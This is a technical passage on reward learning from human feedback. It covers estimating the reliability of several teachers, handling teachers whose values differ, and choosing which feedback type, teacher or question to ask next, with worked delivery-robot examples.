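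*LEMUR* (2026) learns a separate reward model for each teacher instead of merging their feedback. It was tested on a simulated running robot with two goals. One teacher weighted the goals 60 to 40 and the other 40 to 60, and later tests widened the split to 90 to 10 and 10 to 90. At every split, both teachers got over 90% of the reward that training on their true preferences would have given them. The same approach could learn separate reward models from a customer's walks and answers, but the robot would still have to pick one route for the parcel.

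## Learning from several teachers of unequal skill

Reward learners usually combine answers from many people as if one person had given them all. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues note in *Active teacher selection for reward learning* that three well-known language-model projects did this, although their annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

If teachers differ in skill, no single β describes them all. Suppose one teacher has β = 4 and another answers at random. When the better option leads by 1 point, the two pick it 74% of the time on average, which suggests a β of about 1. A teacher with that β would be right 96% of the time when the lead is 3 points, but these two would be right only 75% of the time. To model them separately, the learner has to know who gave each answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that datasets for language models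 don't reliably include this information.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

A learner can estimate how accurate teachers are without knowing any of the right answers, as long as it has at least three teachers. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo compare the same pairs of delivery routes. Ana and Ben agree 74% of the time, Ana and Cleo 66%, and Ben and Cleo 62%. Assume that their mistakes are independent, and that each person is equally accurate whichever option is better. Two people agree when they are both right or both wrong, so if their accuracies are p and q,

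agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q).

The equation becomes simpler if each person's accuracy is replaced by their edge over guessing, 2p − 1, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for someone who is always right:

2 × agreement − 1 = one person's edge × the other's edge.

The three products are 0.48 for Ana and Ben, 0.32 for Ana and Cleo, and 0.24 for Ben and Cleo. Multiplying Ana's two products and dividing by the third gives the square of her edge, which is 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64. Her edge is therefore 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. Ben's edge is 0.48 ÷ 0.8 = 0.6 and Cleo's is 0.32 ÷ 0.8 = 0.4, so their accuracies are 80% and 70%.

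Ana's edge could also be −0.8, which would make the accuracies 10%, 20% and 30%. To rule this out, the learner must assume that each teacher does better than chance. *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (2014) makes the same assumption and adds confidence intervals, because small errors in the agreement rates can greatly change the estimated accuracies. If Ben and Cleo agreed on 57 of 100 comparisons instead of 62, a difference of about one standard error, the formula would put Ana's accuracy at 102%. When there are more teachers and each answers only some of the questions, *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) estimates each person's accuracy several times, in different groups of three.

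The learner should weight each teacher's vote by ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is that teacher's accuracy. This gives 2.20 for Ana, 1.39 for Ben and 0.85 for Cleo. If Ana disagrees with Ben and Cleo, their combined weight of 2.23 is slightly more than hers, and they are right 51% of the time. If Cleo's accuracy were 60%, the learner should side with Ana.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved a more general version of this problem for medical records. Their model allows more than two possible answers and gives each person a separate error rate for each kind of mistake. The method alternates between two steps:

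1. Estimate how probable each answer is, given everyone's current error rates.
2. Re-estimate everyone's error rates, given those probabilities.

For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the method could start by treating the majority's answer as correct. This gives estimated accuracies of 89%, 85% and 77%, which are too high for Ben and Cleo because each person's own vote helps to form the majority. The next round gives 88%, 82% and 72%, and further rounds approach the true values in a procedure that Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure".

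### A reliability term for each rater

With many options to rank, the learner has to estimate their rewards as well. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, add a reliability η to the Bradley–Terry model for each rater. Their method, Crowd-BT, uses

P(rater prefers first) = η × P(first beats second) + (1 − η) × P(second beats first),

where the probabilities on the right come from the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. An η of 1 gives back that model. At 0.5 the rater's answers have no effect, and at 0 the model reverses them.

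A low β suits a teacher who struggles with close calls, while a low η suits one who sometimes doesn't read the question. When the better route leads by 1 point, a teacher with β = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time, and a teacher with η = 0.8 picks it 64% of the time. When it leads by 6 points, the first teacher picks it 95% of the time and the second 80%.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues simulated 100 raters who ranked 100 objects. Crowd-BT started either by trusting everyone or by checking each rater on five comparisons with known answers. The table shows the share of pairs in the right order:

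| Raters' average reliability | Plain Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, trusting everyone at first | Crowd-BT, with five known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 89% | 92% | 92% |
| 67% | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 50% | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| 33% | 17% | 11% | 90% |

In the last row, most raters are usually wrong. Crowd-BT starts by treating them as reliable, which leads it to reverse the good raters' answers and produce a worse ranking than the plain model. Five known answers are enough to prevent this.

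The gain was smaller with real people. When 624 annotators compared the reading difficulty of 491 documents, Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of pairs correctly and plain Bradley–Terry ordered 68.2% correctly. Most of the annotators were reliable, which left little to correct.

### Demonstrators with different strengths

Someone who is good at one part of a task may be bad at another. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each demonstrator a list of skill levels and each situation a list of how much it depends on each skill. Multiplying the two lists item by item, adding up the results and squeezing the total into the range from 0 to 1 gives the person's expertise ρ in that situation. Then

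P(action) = ρ × P(expert takes it) + (1 − ρ) ÷ number of actions.

If an expert would always turn left and there are four possible moves, a demonstrator with ρ = 0.6 turns left 70% of the time. The method, ILEED, jointly learns the expert policy, the demonstrators' skills and the demands of each situation. It learns a policy instead of a reward function, but a reward learner could let β vary in the same way.

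In a test with a robot arm, six people of varying ability gave 300 demonstrations of putting a square nut on a rod. Averaged over seven selections from these demonstrations, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time, compared with 61.6% for a strong imitation method that treated all demonstrators alike. With all 300 demonstrations, both methods succeeded 78% of the time. On chess endgames, ILEED's estimates of players' expertise rose with their ratings, although the ratings were not part of its input.

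These tests used a single skill level per person because letting skill vary by situation did not improve the results. Letting it vary did matter in a simulation with three different tasks in a row, where each of three demonstrators was an expert at one task and acted almost randomly in the others. The best demonstrator scored 0.44 and ILEED scored 0.70. When all three were experts at every task, ILEED scored 0.89 and the demonstrators scored 0.94, so estimating skill lowers the score when the demonstrators are equally skilled.

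We can't infer both the demonstrators' skill and the best policy from their behaviour in one situation. If everyone turns left 70% of the time, perhaps an expert would always turn left and these people have ρ = 0.6, or perhaps they are all experts and turning left 70% of the time is best. Beliaev and colleagues show that behaviour in related situations can distinguish these explanations under some conditions, because the same skills have to explain behaviour in all of them. But their model treats every mistake as random, so if all the demonstrators share a bad habit, ILEED will learn it as expertise.

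### Which teacher to ask

The learner can also use estimates of skill to send each question to the teacher most likely to answer it well. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, simulated four teachers whose β depended on the comparison, so that each was reliable in a different area. A simulated walking robot scored 259 when the learner asked a random teacher each time and 890 when it asked the one with the highest β. On a pole-balancing task the scores were 396 and 756, though they varied widely over the five runs.

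Comparisons between trajectories from two different areas are a problem because no teacher is an expert in both. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried asking teachers to compare similar trajectories instead. This worsened performance on the pole task, possibly because such pairs are often uninformative. Favoring similar pairs on which the learner's reward models also disagreed worked slightly better than the original method. The learner was given each teacher's β for every question, which nobody knows for real people.

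The teacher with the highest β is not always the best one to ask, according to *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023). Suppose the delivery robot has narrowed w down to two equally likely values, 1.5 and 2.5, and can ask someone with the customer's tastes to compare routes A and B. Route B is better by 1 point if w is 1.5 and by 3 points if w is 2.5.

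| Teacher | P(says B) if w = 1.5 | P(says B) if w = 2.5 | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 52% | 57% | 0.002 bits |
| β = 1 | 73% | 95% | 0.072 bits |
| β = 4 | 98% | Almost 100% | 0.009 bits |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0 bits |

A perfect teacher's answer gives the robot no information here, because only a teacher's mistakes can show how large the gap is. If the robot were instead deciding between w = 0 and w = 4, it wouldn't know which route was better, so a perfect teacher's answer would give it 1 bit of information, compared with 0.71 bits from the β = 1 teacher.

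This is why Barnett and colleagues' method, which picks the teacher whose next answer should reduce the error most, tends to choose reliable teachers first and less reliable ones later. They tested it in a simulation with 21 teachers, whose β values ranged from 0 to 4, and 100 questions about restaurants. The method estimated the reward more accurately than always choosing the most reliable teacher did.

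The advantage of a noisy teacher depends on knowing how noisy the teacher is, because we can't tell from choices alone whether the teacher has a low β (chooses more randomly) or the options differ little in reward.

The size of the gap also has to affect the decision. Route B is the best of the three routes whether w is 1.5 or 2.5, so the robot would gain nothing by finding out which value is right. The size does matter in an example from Freedman and colleagues, where a system recommends conferences to a student. At one conference, 80% of the papers are about applications and 20% are theory, while at another, 20% are about applications and 80% are benchmarks. If application, theory and benchmark papers are worth 8, 1 and 5 to the student, the first conference averages 6.6 and the second 5.6. If application papers are worth 6 instead, the averages are 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference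 is better. The order of the three kinds is the same in both cases, so a professor who never makes mistakes can't show which conference to recommend.

However, the noisy professor in this example has a β of only 0.01. That professor would prefer an application paper to a benchmark paper 50.7% of the time in the first case and 50.2% in the second. Separating the two cases by two standard errors would take about 40,000 answers, but the simulations lasted only 1,000 steps.

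Those simulations tested a planner that decides at each step whether to recommend a conference or ask a professor, and which professor to ask. It earned more reward than a version that couldn't choose the professor, probably because one of the three professors answered at random and the noisy one answered almost at random. It also earned more than learners that asked all their questions in an initial phase, as most RLHF systems do.

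If the teachers' reliability is unknown, the learner has to use some of its questions to estimate it. One version of Crowd-BT chooses both the pair and the rater by expected information, with an adjustable bonus for learning about raters. With no bonus, accuracy in a simulation rose quickly and then fell, because the learner kept sending questions to bad raters. When the bonus was too large, the learner learned little about the ranking at first. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also chooses questions and teachers together, for language models, and reports better results than choosing only one of them.

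### Human and AI raters

Researchers now use the same ideas for language-model data. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) alternates between estimating annotators' error rates and estimating the true preferences, much as Dawid and Skene did, and weights the training data accordingly. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds rater quality to a Bayesian version of the Bradley–Terry model. Crowd-BT is still used, for example as one of the methods compared in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026).

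An AI rater could be one more teacher in any of these models, since the equations don't require teachers to be human. But two copies of an AI model, or two models with similar training, are likely to make the same mistakes, and the equations assume that teachers' mistakes are independent.

Suppose Ben, who is still right 80% of the time, works alongside two AI raters that are each right 70% of the time. Ben's mistakes are independent of theirs, so he agrees with each of them 62% of the time, but the two AI raters agree with each other 94% of the time. The formula then gives an accuracy of 97% for each AI rater and 63% for Ben. The learner would follow the AI raters whenever they agreed, so Ben's answers would have little effect.

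Adding a second human rater can expose the problem. If Dora is also right 80% of the time, and her mistakes are independent of everyone else's, estimating accuracies from Ben, Dora and one AI rater gives the correct values of 80%, 80% and 70%. The AI rater's estimated accuracy is then 97% in one group and 70% in another, but the two estimates would match if the raters' mistakes were independent and there were enough data. This check fails if Ben and Dora share mistakes too, for instance because both are impressed by confident answers.

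### When the minority is right

People can share mistakes simply because some questions are hard. Suppose Ana now answers all of 100 questions correctly, while Ben and Cleo get the 80 easy ones right and give the same wrong answers to the 20 hard ones. Ben and Cleo always agree with each other, and each agrees with Ana 80% of the time. The formula therefore gives Ben and Cleo an accuracy of 100% and Ana 80%, the reverse of their true accuracies.

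Comparisons with known answers help only if they include hard ones. On five easy questions, all three people would get perfect scores, and the learner would go back to following the majority. The simplest way to get known answers is to use questions that everyone can agree on, but these are likely to be easy. Chen, Bennett and colleagues suggest using pairs on which at least 90% of more than ten annotators agree, but such pairs could never reveal a minority that was right.

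### When teachers want different things

All these methods assume that the teachers share one reward function and differ only in how well they judge it. Suppose ten people live in the delivery robot's building. Nine don't care about the rug (w = 0), and Rosa, who has to clean it, has w = 4. These methods will estimate a w near 0 and treat most of Rosa's answers as errors. Crowd-BT would give her an η near 0 and reverse her answers, so each time she asked the robot to avoid the rug, her answer would count as a vote for driving over it.

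Asking someone the same question again can help distinguish their values from random mistakes. Someone who slips at random and is right 70% of the time will give the same answer twice only 58% of the time, whereas Rosa will almost always repeat that B is better than A. But a person with a systematic bias will also repeat their answers.

The learner can also check whether a different reward function would explain the answers. Suppose Rosa compares each pair of routes four times. She always prefers B to A and C to A, and prefers C to B three times out of four. With β = 1 in the second and third rows, the probabilities of these answers are:

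| Explanation | Probability of Rosa's answers |
|---|---|
| She answers at random | 0.02% |
| She has w = 0, like her neighbours, but gets every comparison backwards (η = 0) | 2.4% |
| She has w = 4 | 10.4% |

The answers almost rule out random guessing, but they favour the rug explanation over the explanation that Rosa answers backwards by a factor of only about four. The rest of the case for believing Rosa depends on assuming that people mostly try to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that no amount of observed behaviour can establish that assumption.

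The learner can consider such explanations only if it has a separate reward function for each person. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) give each demonstrator a reward function and a noise level, both drawn from distributions that the whole group shares. When someone has given few demonstrations, the learner can therefore use what it knows about the others. But if it assumes that people are very similar, it will still pull Rosa's w towards her neighbours'.

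In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) train a single model to infer a new person's reward function from examples of their choices. They prove that a simplified one-layer version can remain wrong about some people even with unlimited comparisons, and that adding response times can fix this, because a quick answer suggests a strong preference. This is a limit of the one-layer model rather than of comparisons, because if a person follows the Bradley–Terry model with a known β, enough varied comparisons determine how much they care about each feature.

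Many current methods still assume that annotators don't differ in their values. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* assumes that every comparison has one true preference, although it mentions subjective topics as a major source of disagreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that some annotators may have no preference on a question and answer only because someone asked. It would be a mistake to treat such answers as values, just as it would be to treat Rosa's answers as errors.

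Choosing teachers by estimated reliability can make the problem worse, because the learner may stop querying people whose reliability it has estimated wrongly. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β could correlate with education or cultural background, and suggest auditing the estimates and setting fairness limits on who gets asked. Their own method assumes shared values, and they leave combining different values to social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions.

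In Rosa's building, a robot that maximised the sum of everyone's rewards would still take route A over the rug, because route B would give each of her nine neighbours 2 points less and Rosa only 6 more. But the residents might agree that the robot should take route C when it delivers Rosa's own parcels. The robot can do that only if it has kept her reward function separate from theirs.

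## Choosing which feedback to ask for next

Feedback takes people's time, so a learner should ask for whatever will teach it the most. Expected information gain measures how much a question should reduce the learner's uncertainty about the reward function, averaged over the possible answers:

expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer.

Uncertainty here means entropy, the sum of −p × log₂ p over the candidate reward functions, in bits. With w equally likely to be 0, 1 or 4, the delivery robot starts with log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Suppose it asks whether route B or route C is better, and the customer has β = 1:

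| Answer | Chance of this answer | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 4 | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is better | 70% | 45% | 42% | 13% | 1.42 bits |
| C is better | 30% | 5% | 13% | 81% | 0.85 bits |

An average of 1.25 bits of uncertainty remains after the answer, so the question reduces uncertainty by 0.33 bits on average. Bıyık and colleagues instead subtract the person's own uncertainty about the answer from the robot's, which always gives the same result as this calculation. Their method is often easier to compute because it doesn't require a posterior for every possible answer.

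A demonstration is worth 0.64 bits, so the robot should ask for one if the only comparison it can show is B against C. But if the customer is clumsy with the controls and has β = 0.1 for demonstrations only, a demonstration is worth 0.03 bits, and the robot should ask for the comparison.

### How the teacher's reliability changes the best question

The best feedback type can change even when the teacher is equally reliable at all of them. If the delivery robot can show any pair of routes, its best comparison is A against C:

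| β for both types | Demonstration | Comparison of A with C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 1 | 0.64 bits | 0.76 bits |
| 2 | 0.92 bits | 0.88 bits |
| 4 | 1.09 bits | 0.92 bits |

Ghosal and colleagues found the same pattern on their simulated grids, where comparisons were more informative than demonstrations at low β and less informative at high β. They explain it with a small model in which a few options reveal a lot about the reward and many mediocre ones reveal little. A noisy demonstrator often chooses a mediocre option, whereas the robot can build a comparison from two revealing ones. But a comparison tests only one thing at a time, so if the reward has many unknown parts, the robot may ask about one that the person doesn't care about.

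A learner with the wrong β can therefore ask the wrong question as well as misread the answer. Ghosal and colleagues separated these problems by giving some learners the correct β for only one of the two steps. When the simulated teacher was very good at comparisons (β = 10) and very bad at demonstrations (β = 0.1), having the correct β for choosing questions was particularly important. In another test, the teacher was best at demonstrations and the learner assumed β = 10 for every type of feedback. The learner still correctly asked mostly for demonstrations, but it trusted them far too much, so having the correct β mattered more for interpreting answers than for choosing questions.

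In another test of this, seven people gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions. The demonstrations were deliberately hard, because the marker moved six times a second and kept sliding if the person didn't press a key. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how long each trajectory spent on each colour of tile. The learner fitted β on four of the reward functions and was then tested on inferring the fifth.

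When the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons, fitting β led to much better results than assuming β = 1 (p = 0.0001). The benefit was smaller with demonstrations alone (p = 0.02), and there was no significant difference with comparisons alone (p = 0.34). The 35 trials came from only seven people, so the smallest p-value may overstate the certainty. The interface also ensured that one type of feedback was much more reliable than the other, and a single default β should do worst under that condition.

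### INQUIRE

Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2022), in *INQUIRE*, describe a robot learner that chooses among demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and simple verdicts of good or bad. It samples random trajectories from the robot's current position and works out which of them each possible answer would accept and which it would reject. A demonstration accepts one trajectory and rejects all the others, while a correction accepts the new trajectory and rejects only the robot's original. The probability of an answer is then

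P(answer) = sum of exp(β × reward) over accepted trajectories ÷ the same sum over accepted and rejected ones.

This puts all four types on the same scale, so INQUIRE can find the best question of each type and ask the one with the highest

score = expected information gain ÷ log(cost).

In the tests, a demonstration cost 20, a correction 15, a comparison 10 and a verdict 5. Dividing by the logarithm of the cost reduces the effect of these differences, so a demonstration costs four times as much as a verdict but needs only 1.9 times as much information to be chosen. For the delivery robot, this puts the demonstration well ahead of the comparison of B with C, whereas dividing by the cost itself would put the comparison very slightly ahead. The scores also depend on the units of cost. Multiplying all the costs by ten would mean the demonstration needed only 1.4 times as much information as the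 verdict.

Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE with a simulated teacher on four tasks, with 20 questions each. The tasks were estimating eight numbers directly, controlling a simple moving system, landing a spacecraft and arranging toppings on a pizza. When INQUIRE didn't account for the effort of answering, it asked for 14 to 18 corrections in the estimation task, which didn't allow demonstrations, and then switched to comparisons. In the other three tasks, it began with one demonstration and then asked almost entirely for comparisons. When it did account for effort, it asked for more verdicts.

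On average across the tasks, INQUIRE learned more accurate rewards and better behaviour than both DemPref, which always started with three demonstrations, and learners that used only one type of feedback. Its lead was clearest when all 20 questions had to start from the same position, because a second demonstration from there would mostly repeat the first.

The result against DemPref is weak evidence for choosing feedback types flexibly, because INQUIRE usually settled on much the same order and DemPref used an older rule for choosing its comparisons. The results against single feedback types are more convincing, though the simulated teacher never made a mistake. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that real people make different mistakes with different types, and that a mistaken verdict can convey the opposite of what the person meant. INQUIRE also interprets "good" as if the person had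 picked that trajectory over all the others, whereas the simulated teacher approved anything in the top quarter.

In *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, Callaghan (2023) found that the form of a robot's reward function also affects which types of feedback it asks for. The robot typically learned best when its reward function had the same form as the teacher's.

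### Choosing where to ask

INQUIRE has to ask from wherever the robot happens to be. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the situations as well as the type of feedback. Their robot already knows its task but not which side effects people mind, such as breaking a vase on the way. It repeats these steps until it has used up its budget:

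1. Group the states by features, such as whether there is a vase and whether the floor has a carpet.
2. Pick states from every group, with more from groups where the last round of feedback contradicted the robot's predictions.
3. Choose a feedback type and ask about those states.
4. Retrain a model that predicts how bad each action's side effects are.

For step 3, the robot picks the type with the highest

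score = chance of getting an answer ÷ (mismatch × cost) + √(ln t ÷ times used),

where t is the number of the current round. The mismatch is the difference between the feedback and the model's predictions after training on it. Anand and Saisubramanian call this quantity information gain, but because they divide by it, a type scores higher when the mismatch is small. In effect, the robot prefers types that its model has managed to learn from. The last term encourages it to try neglected types. In round ten it adds 1.5 to the score of a type used once and 0.7 to that of a type used five times.

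In four simulated tasks, this method caused about as little harm as the best alternative, or less. The alternatives included always asking for the least demanding type of feedback, always asking for the type people were most likely to provide, and Ghosal and colleagues' approach. Avoiding harm made the robot slower. In a city navigation task, its average cost of reaching the goal was 49, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored side effects and 51 for one that knew the true penalties.

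The best order of feedback types varied between tasks. Demonstrations worked better before corrections when the robot had to push a box, but better after them when it had to avoid vases. This is evidence against always asking for demonstrations first, at least for learning about side effects.

Anand and Saisubramanian assumed that every answer was correct and that the robot knew in advance how much effort each type of feedback took and how likely people were to provide it. Choosing which states to ask about was also easy in these tasks. The vase task had only three combinations of features, so three groups covered every kind of state. Forming useful groups would be much harder for a robot that relies on camera images.

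### Information that doesn't change behaviour

A robot can learn a lot about the reward function from a question whose answer doesn't help it act. Suppose the delivery robot doesn't know whether the customer minds scratches on a marble floor that none of its routes crosses. If yes and no are equally likely, an honest answer gives the robot one bit of information, more than any single comparison of the three routes would, but the robot would take the same route whatever the answer.

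Expected improvement in behaviour measures this directly. With no feedback, the robot should take route B, for an expected reward of −5.67. If it first asks the customer to compare A with C, it should take whichever route they prefer, and the expected reward rises to −4.76. Asking the rug question therefore raises the expected reward by 0.91 points, while asking the marble question doesn't change it.

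*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food but has time for only a few moves. It can ask how much the person likes cherries, pears, apples and corn. Only two plans could be best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A learner that tries to learn the whole reward equally well would ask about all four.

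Their method, IDRL, chooses each question as follows:

1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior and find a good policy for each.
2. Pick the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question that should reveal the most about that difference.

The third step works for ratings as well as comparisons, and for single states as well as whole trajectories. In simulated driving and robot-control tasks, IDRL needed significantly fewer questions than earlier methods to reach similar or better performance. It requires extra computation because it has to find a good policy for each sampled reward function. Lindner and colleagues reduce this computation by updating the policies only occasionally and starting from the previous ones.

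Learning more of the reward function can help if the robot moves to a new environment. If the customer's next home has marble everywhere, the marble question was the right one to ask. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends choosing questions by information gain about the reward when researchers want to know the reward itself, as in studies of animal behaviour. It warns that this measure can lead to questions about states the robot already knows to avoid.

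*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer decide which differences between reward functions matter. The learner asks the question that is expected to make two reward functions drawn at random from the posterior agree most. The designer can define agreement as predicting the same answers, ranking trajectories in the same way or having a small EPIC distance. A designer who collects feedback in a simulator can measure agreement on trajectories from the real robot. The method improved on ordinary information gain by up to 85% at learning rewards that transferred to new settings, but the designer has to know roughly where the robot will go.

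A more cautious learner can judge each request for feedback by its least helpful answer instead of its average one, as *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes. Asking the customer to compare A with C reduces the delivery robot's uncertainty by at least 0.58 bits. A demonstration could reduce it by as little as 0.19 bits, if the customer walks route B.

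### When the robot is wrong about what it knows

All these scores come from the robot's current beliefs, so a robot that is confidently wrong can undervalue the question that would reveal its mistake. For example, after the clumsy customer with w = 4 demonstrates route A, the robot has almost ruled out w = 4. Its estimate of the value of comparing A with C therefore falls from 0.76 bits to 0.05, and it would ask a different question. The method of Merker and colleagues can help by making the robot uncertain about neglected features again, which restores the value of questions about them.

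Another difficulty is that language-model developers rarely have an exact posterior. The 2026 statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the textbook, describes methods that use a local approximation to the reward model to choose informative prompts and pairs of answers. It notes that researchers haven't fully studied how good these approximations are for deep networks.

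### Questions that people can answer

Information gain favours questions that people can answer reliably, but it doesn't account for effort. Comparing two ten-minute videos might be easy to get right but tedious. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) cites research showing that difficult questions can frustrate people and that people want to be able to say they are unsure. Ghosal and colleagues leave time and mental effort out of their calculations, and the effort values in INQUIRE's tests were only examples.

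The most informative questions can also confuse people about what the robot has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) points out that such questions can seem arbitrary or misleading to the person answering. If the delivery robot keeps showing routes across the rug, the customer may think it has learned nothing, when it is checking the last detail it is unsure about.

The robot can instead explain which features it is uncertain about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, it looks for features that vary widely across a person's demonstrations, which suggests that the person wasn't paying attention to them. It then names those features and asks for a demonstration that makes them clear. The user study compared these requests with giving people no guidance and with letting them watch the robot's current behaviour. The requests led to significantly more accurate rewards than random requests.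 However, a feature can also vary because the person doesn't care about it, in which case the request wastes their time.

### Looking only one step ahead

Most of these methods choose the best next question without planning the ones after it. Ellis and colleagues explain that planning a whole sequence is intractable because the best later questions depend on answers the robot hasn't received yet.

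This can make a robot stop asking questions too early. Suppose a shortcut through a garden is 3 points better than route B, but the customer may object to the mud or to disturbing the dog. The two objections are independent, and each has a probability of one half and would lower the shortcut's score by 8 points. If the robot asks about the mud and the customer doesn't mind it, the shortcut is still 1 point worse than B on average because of the possible objection about the dog. Neither answer alone can change the route, so a robot that considers only how its next question could improve its behaviour would ask neither. Asking both would improve the result by 0.75 points on average, because there is a 25% chance that the customer has no objection and the robot can take the shortcut.

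Plain information gain would avoid this problem, since each answer gives one bit of information. Ellis and colleagues show that choosing one question at a time is close to optimal if extra answers never make the expected score worse and have diminishing returns. The garden example doesn't have diminishing returns, because the second answer improves the expected score more than the first.

### When the person chooses the feedback type

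Outside a training session, people often decide for themselves whether to push the robot, stop it or say something. Jeon and colleagues call this decision meta-choice and count it as evidence about the reward function too.

Suppose the delivery robot sets off on route A and the customer presses stop, which loses them 6 points because they have to fetch the parcel themselves. If the only alternative was to let the robot continue, at β = 1 the probability of w = 4 rises to 78%. If the customer could also have nudged the robot onto route B, the probability rises to 84%. A customer with w = 1 would have lost only 5 points on route B, so they would probably have nudged the robot instead of stopping it.

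This example puts all the options in one choice set. Jeon and colleagues instead model the choice of feedback type separately, with its own rationality coefficient, β₀. The reward of choosing a type is the average reward of the behaviour it would lead to.

They tested the idea on a grid where a robot had to reach a goal without crossing lava. When every available correction led through the lava, the person's best choice was to switch the robot off, and a robot that accounted for this became more confident that lava was bad. When a correction could avoid the lava, the person's choice not to switch the robot off showed how much they wanted it to reach the goal. The advantage over a robot that ignored the choice of feedback type grew as β₀ increased.

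If people choose the type of feedback at random and the robot assumes that they choose carefully, it learns a much worse reward function. Errors in β₀ do much less harm when people choose at least moderately well. Jeon and colleagues therefore suggest ignoring the choice of type if a person seems bad at making it. They also acknowledge that effort affects the choice, since a customer may press stop only because the button was closer than the robot, but their experiments leave this out.
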